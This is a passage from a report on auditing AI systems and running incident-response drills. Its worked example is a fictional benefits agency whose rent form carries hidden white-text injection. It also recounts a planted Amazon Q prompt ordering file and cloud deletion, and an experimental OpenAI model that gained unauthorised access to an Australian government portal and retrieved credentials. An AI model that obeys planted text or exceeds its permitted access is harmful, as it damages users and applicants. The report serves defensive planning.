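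Qualified people are also scarce. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety. Many of those specialists have presumably worked for the developers, and California bars people from an audit if they had a major role in its subject at the audited company during the previous 12 months. Rules that protect independence therefore shrink an already small pool. California's register won't solve this, because it requires a description of the auditor's methods but no examination, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

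The shortage is less serious for the benefits agency than for a frontier developer, because an experienced database auditor can check permissions, approvals and change records without knowing how a language model works. The agency needs an AI specialist only for the filters, the model tests and the thresholds.

### When the documents are right and the system is weak

An organisation can satisfy every item on a checklist, with accurate documents, and still have a system that fails. For example, an auditor of the Claude Code test that Anthropic commissioned could have confirmed that the testers followed their plan and counted correctly, but Johann Rehberger's new attack got through.

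Auditors can reduce this risk by repeating some of the work themselves. The agency's auditor could upload her own test lease to a copy of the system and follow it through the filter, the model, the program and the logs. She could also send a direct request to every function that writes to a payment field, which would have exposed the older function that the design record omitted. These tests add a few days to the audit and make it partly a penetration test, but they show both whether the agency documented the control and whether it works.

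Her conclusion should be no broader than the evidence. For the payment rule, after repairs and a second visit, it might read:

> Between 1 March and 31 August, the database recorded 2,460 changes of payee, and each had a caseworker's approval. In our tests, every function that can write to a payment field rejected an unapproved change. We did not examine the supplier's model or assess whether caseworkers read the requests they approved.

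## How incident drills test people, plans and systems

An auditor can confirm that the agency has a written plan for security incidents, but an incident drill tests whether staff can carry it out. In the drill's scenario, the other defences have failed and an unauthorised input is already affecting decisions. Staff have to find the input, limit the damage and correct the decisions.

### Kinds of drill

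The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from an industry group, describes four kinds of exercise. The simplest is a tabletop exercise, in which a facilitator describes an incident step by step and participants say what they would do. It takes a few hours and can't break anything. It often reveals gaps in authority, such as when two managers each assume the other decides whether to switch the system off. It rarely reveals technical faults, because participants can say they would restore a backup without finding out whether it works.

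A technical drill tests one task with real tools. An engineer might have to find every claim that contains a certain sentence, or restore last month's version of the system, while a colleague times her.

A cross-functional exercise, similar to what emergency planners call a functional exercise, includes everyone who would be involved in a real response, including lawyers, press officers and caseworkers. They make the phone calls, write the letters and work on a test copy of the system while the organisers update them on the simulated incident. This shows where one team delays another, for example when the lawyers need a count of affected applicants that the engineers haven't started.

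In an adversarial simulation, a red team carries out an attack and the organisers measure how staff respond. If staff get no warning, the simulation can also test whether they notice the attack, whereas participants in an announced exercise already know that something is wrong. A simulation on the live system is the most realistic kind of drill, but it needs safeguards, such as invented claims, a block on paying them and a code word that ends the exercise.

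The Coalition recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, with a different scenario each time. A live simulation takes much more preparation, so the agency might manage one a year.

### How AI incidents differ

In a conventional attack, investigators look for a malicious program, a stolen password or an altered file. A hidden line in a lease is only text, so a virus scanner doesn't detect it and the model's files don't change. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) advises investigators to treat the wording of inputs as evidence, alongside system logs and network traffic. The Coalition warns that attackers can also target AI tools that analyse evidence, so the agency's investigators should isolate any model they use to summarise the suspicious leases.

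A fault may also fail to recur when engineers try to reproduce it. Microsoft points out that responders traditionally replay an incident to find the defect and confirm the repair worked, but this is unreliable with a model whose answers vary. An engineer who sees one normal rerun may close the case even though the fault is real. The Coalition advises organisations to save the original outputs for this reason.

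OWASP includes decisions the system has already influenced in the "blast radius" of an AI incident, along with the affected models, datasets and connected services. The agency therefore has to find people who received the wrong amount of benefit, some of whom may never complain.

The repair may also depend on a supplier. The Coalition makes model suppliers responsible for the model's basic robustness and the servers that run it, and makes the organisations that use the model responsible for their prompts, filters and incident detection. The agency can change a filter itself, but it can't retrain a supplier's hosted model, so its plan needs an emergency contact at the supplier and a way to process claims without the model.

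### CISA's exercises and later guidance

In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia discussing a simulated attack on an AI system. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, a second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The finished playbook, which CISA published in January 2025, explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents with the government and each other, but it is less useful for deciding what one agency should do about its own system.

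NIST (2025) revised SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, in April 2025 and organised it around the six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework. NIST keeps detailed advice on a website instead of in the guide, because good practice changes too quickly for a fixed document. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Updated Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations* suggests periodic tabletop exercises as one way to carry out the guide's recommendations.

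OWASP's guide followed in July 2025 and the Coalition's in October, and both give advice specific to AI. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) gives a framework for extending an organisation's existing incident response to AI. For a public agency, the easiest starting point may be the City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template with five phases: preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and post-incident activity.

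### Nine days of wrong rents

Suppose the benefits agency runs a cross-functional exercise in 2028, after the AI Act's duties on its system have begun. In the scenario, someone used a contractor's account nine days ago to replace the blank rent form for landlords on the agency's website with a copy containing a line of white text. The line states that the rent includes heating. Housing benefit does not cover heating in this example, so the system deducts 80 a month from the award. The filter misses the line because it looks like an ordinary fact.

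The organisers load 540 invented housing claims into a test copy of the system, about 60 for each of the nine days. The participants are a duty manager, two engineers, a security analyst, the head of the housing team, a lawyer and a press officer. The organisers play everyone else. The participants know an exercise is taking place, but not what has happened.

| Time | What participants learn | What they must decide |
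|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | A welfare adviser phones about three tenants with the same unexplained deduction | Is this an appeal or a possible security incident? |
| 09:40 | On one form, the landlord ticked "heating not included", but the system recorded the opposite | Should the duty manager declare an incident? |
| 10:20 | An engineer finds the white text, but 3 of 10 reruns give the right rent | Can a normal rerun clear a claim? |
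| 11:15 | The contractor's account can edit 14 forms, including those for sickness benefit | Should the system stop drafting those decisions too? |
| 12:00 | The supplier promises a reply within two working days | What can the agency repair without the supplier? |
| 13:30 | The 17:00 payment run includes 48 tenants whose awards are too low | Should the agency stop the payments? |
| 14:30 | A journalist asks whether hackers are cutting people's benefits | Who answers, and what can they confirm? |
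| 15:30 | The system still gets the rent wrong after the engineers restore a backup from five days ago | Which saved version is clean? |

The payment question tests whether people stop everything by reflex. Stopping the run would leave 48 tenants without money for rent, so the agency should send the low payments on time and add the missing 80 as soon as it can.

### Who may switch the system off

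The guides differ on who decides to take a model offline. The Coalition makes the incident commander accountable for the decision, while lawyers advise and an engineer carries it out. OWASP assigns the decision to a model governance lead, who also checks documentation and versions. Either arrangement can work, but the agency's plan has to name one person and a deputy for every shift.

The duty manager suits the role because somebody always holds that post. She should be able to switch off drafting without asking anyone, because a false alarm does less harm than a delay. If the system stops drafting housing decisions for a day, caseworkers have to prepare about 60 by hand. At an extra 40 minutes each, that adds 40 hours of work and means some overtime. If the alarm is real and she leaves the system on, it will cause about 13 more wrong decisions a day at the rate in this scenario, and tenants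 will lose money. Switching the system back on is riskier, so that should take two people.

She can also switch off only part of the system. At 10:20 the evidence concerns housing claims, so sickness claims can continue. At 11:15 she learns that the intruder could have altered the sickness forms too, so she should stop those drafts until an engineer has compared all 14 forms with clean copies.

The Coalition advises making forensic copies before containment. The engineers can still stop new drafts at once without destroying evidence. They should then copy the altered form, logs, prompts and search index before changing or restoring anything.

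### Finding the affected applicants

Searching the stored text of every upload for the hidden sentence finds 190 claims. A search for files with the same hash as the altered form, which an engineer might try first, finds nothing because each landlord's answers produced a different file. Forms that landlords printed and scanned don't contain the sentence, since white text doesn't show on paper.

The team then compares each saved draft with the visible answers on the form, because rerunning the claims would give a different list. The wrong deduction appears in 133 of the 190 drafts. Caseworkers noticed 12 of these errors before signing, which leaves 121 wrong decisions.

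The search could also have missed a variant of the hidden line, so somebody has to check the other 350 claims. If caseworkers read 60 of them at random and find no errors, up to 15 of the 350 could still be wrong at the usual 95% confidence. Because people's rent is at stake, it is worth reading all 350. At ten minutes each, that takes about 58 hours, which eight caseworkers could do in a day.

Because the organisers planted all 121 errors, they can count the ones the team missed, which nobody could do after a real incident.

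Each affected tenant needs a corrected decision, the missing money, and a letter that explains the mistake and how to appeal. The participants should write and check at least ten of these during the drill. If each takes 25 minutes, all 121 will take about 50 hours.

### Restoring a known good state

The team can't use the backup from five days ago because it contains the altered form. They need a version from before the intrusion and have to reapply any legitimate changes made to the guidance since then. Before restoring that version, an engineer should compare its blank form with the copy that the housing team originally approved. If someone used the contractor's account to make other changes before altering the form, even a ten-day-old backup may contain those changes.

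After the restoration, the system's notes on a claim may still contain "rent includes heating", and landlords who saved the altered form may keep sending it for months. The agency therefore has to correct the notes and make the software reject any value that comes from text a caseworker can't see. The engineers then upload 20 altered forms and 20 unaltered ones, several times each, before the system drafts real decisions again.

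### Measuring the response

OWASP gives example targets for a critical incident: containment within 15 minutes, removal of the cause within four hours and recovery within eight. It rates an incident by its worst effect, so a serious effect on tenants would make the incident serious even if no data leaked. The agency could adapt these targets and score the drill like this:

| Measure | How to time it | Target | Result in this example |
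|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | From the adviser's call to the declaration of an incident | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Contain | From the declaration to the last housing draft | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Notify | From the call to a first report that is ready for the supervisor | 8 hours | 7 hours |
| Recover the service | From the declaration until the restored copy passes its tests | 8 hours | 7 hours 30 minutes |
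| Recover the decisions | From the declaration to the last corrected decision | 5 working days | 6 working days, estimated |

The report on the drill should also state that the altered form was in use for nine days before the call. The scenario fixed that figure, so it doesn't measure the team's performance, but it is far longer than any delay staff controlled that morning.

In this example drill, containment took three times as long as it should have because the duty manager tried to reach the director first, although the plan let her act alone. She needs to hear from the director, in front of her colleagues, that nobody will blame her for a false alarm. The plan was already clear, so rewriting it wouldn't help.

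The Coalition advises holding a review that doesn't assign blame within one or two weeks of resolving an incident, and giving each improvement an owner. The agency can review a drill the same way and also give each improvement a deadline. If the engineers change how they search for hidden text, they should repeat that part of the drill.

### Reporting under Article 73

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the public body that supervises such systems. The provider must report immediately once it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The outer limits run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

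| Type of serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider can send an incomplete first report and add the rest later. The agency is both provider and deployer, so it can't gain time by arguing that only the caseworkers knew. To be safe, it should count the reporting deadline from the adviser's call, not from the discovery of the white text.

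It is less clear whether 121 wrong deductions make a serious incident. The Act's definition covers death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. A deduction of 80 a month may not count as serious harm to property. The deductions could still qualify if, for example, the false line appeared only on forms for disabled tenants and so caused unlawful discrimination. The lawyer has to decide with incomplete facts, which is a good reason to include the decision in the drill. Reporting early does the agency little harm if the report turns out to be unnecessary.

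Article 73 also restricts the repair. The provider must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who restores the system at 15:30 could break this rule if nobody has contacted the authorities. Copying the evidence helps, but the agency should still send a short notice before the repair.

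Other deadlines may apply to the same incident. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that NIS2, the EU's network security law, may require a separate notification when an AI incident disrupts essential services. Under EU data protection law, an organisation generally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach that puts people at risk. A breach can involve unlawfully altering personal data as well as disclosing it. In the drill, the data protection report would be due on the third day after the call, long before the 15-day limit.

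### The Medicare portal

Real responses can take much longer. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products and had asked it to research public spending on medicines. The model found a way to run commands on a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare and the welfare service Centrelink. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed. Nobody had planted an instruction, and the AI system gained unauthorised access rather than being attacked itself, but notification of the incident still reached a public agency much like the one in this report.

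Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from documents the government gave to parliament. The access took place early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia on 10 September | At least 29 days |
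| From the email to the moment staff saw it | 35.5 hours |
| From then until Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September | About 4 days |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing earlier tests after the Hugging Face attack. It attributed the delay before the email to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Article 73 did not apply, but a 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email.

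The email went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw it on a Friday afternoon and began validating it on Monday. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. These delays would not show up in a drill that begins with everyone in a meeting room. The benefits agency should start one of its drills with an email to its own public mailbox on a Friday evening.

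The slower response can be defended, because Services Australia rated the impact as low, and pranksters could easily disrupt an agency that shut down a service after every unverified email. But Services Australia could have phoned OpenAI on the Friday to confirm that the email was genuine, then restricted the portal while its testers investigated.

OpenAI's first account of the damage was also incomplete. Its email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the company's public statement ten days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A drill should therefore include a correction from the supplier that requires the team to revise what it has already told ministers and the public.

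OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the access and concedes that the company should have responded better. In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the case, including mandatory reporting within a set time (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). The government had not yet decided how long companies would have. Those that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, which should encourage them to report early, even with incomplete information.

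### A planted prompt in Amazon Q

An incident at Amazon in July 2025 is closer to the altered rent form. On 13 July, an attacker planted a prompt in the software that connects Amazon Q Developer, a programming assistant, to a widely used code editor. The prompt was an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon sent it to users in an official release on 17 July. Outside researchers reported the problem on 23 July, and Amazon replaced the release within about a day. Amazon said an error in the attacker's code had stopped the prompt from working.

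The prompt was in Amazon's software for ten days before the company reacted, about as long as the altered form in the drill. In both cases an outsider noticed the problem first, and fixing it took far less time than discovering it. In most drills, staff practise the repair, but the agency would probably gain more from an unannounced test in which a security analyst places an altered form, attached to an invented claim, among live documents to see who notices it.

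### Do drills improve later performance?

NIST, OWASP and the Coalition all support exercises, but there is little direct evidence that exercises make responses to real AI incidents faster or better. Serious incidents are rare and differ from one another. An agency that has one every three years will have about three in a decade, too few to compare its performance before and after it started drills. Comparing organisations is also difficult, because those that hold frequent drills probably have more staff and better equipment too.

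The research on health emergencies is older and larger. Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed it in 2017 and found that exercises tended to improve participants' knowledge and confidence. Much of that evidence came from participants' own reports soon after an exercise, so it is a weak guide to how they would perform in a real emergency months later, and confidence that exceeds their ability could even do harm.

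Better scores in repeated drills are weak evidence that a team has improved. A team that finds the hidden white text in ten minutes the second time may just remember where it was. The next scenario should use a different attack, such as a falsified guidance page, and have different staff on duty.

The agency could run a small experiment to test whether drills help. If it has six regional offices, it could draw lots to choose three to hold a drill, then give all six the same unannounced test three months later. The other three could hold their drill after the test. If drills made no difference, the three trained offices would have a 1 in 20 chance of taking the top three places. Such a result would be modest evidence from one agency, but better than a questionnaire.

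The case for drills is stronger when they serve as inspections rather than training. The benefits drill showed that a recent backup contained the altered form and that the duty manager did not believe she could act alone. The agency can fix both problems the same week, whether or not the participants get better at handling incidents.
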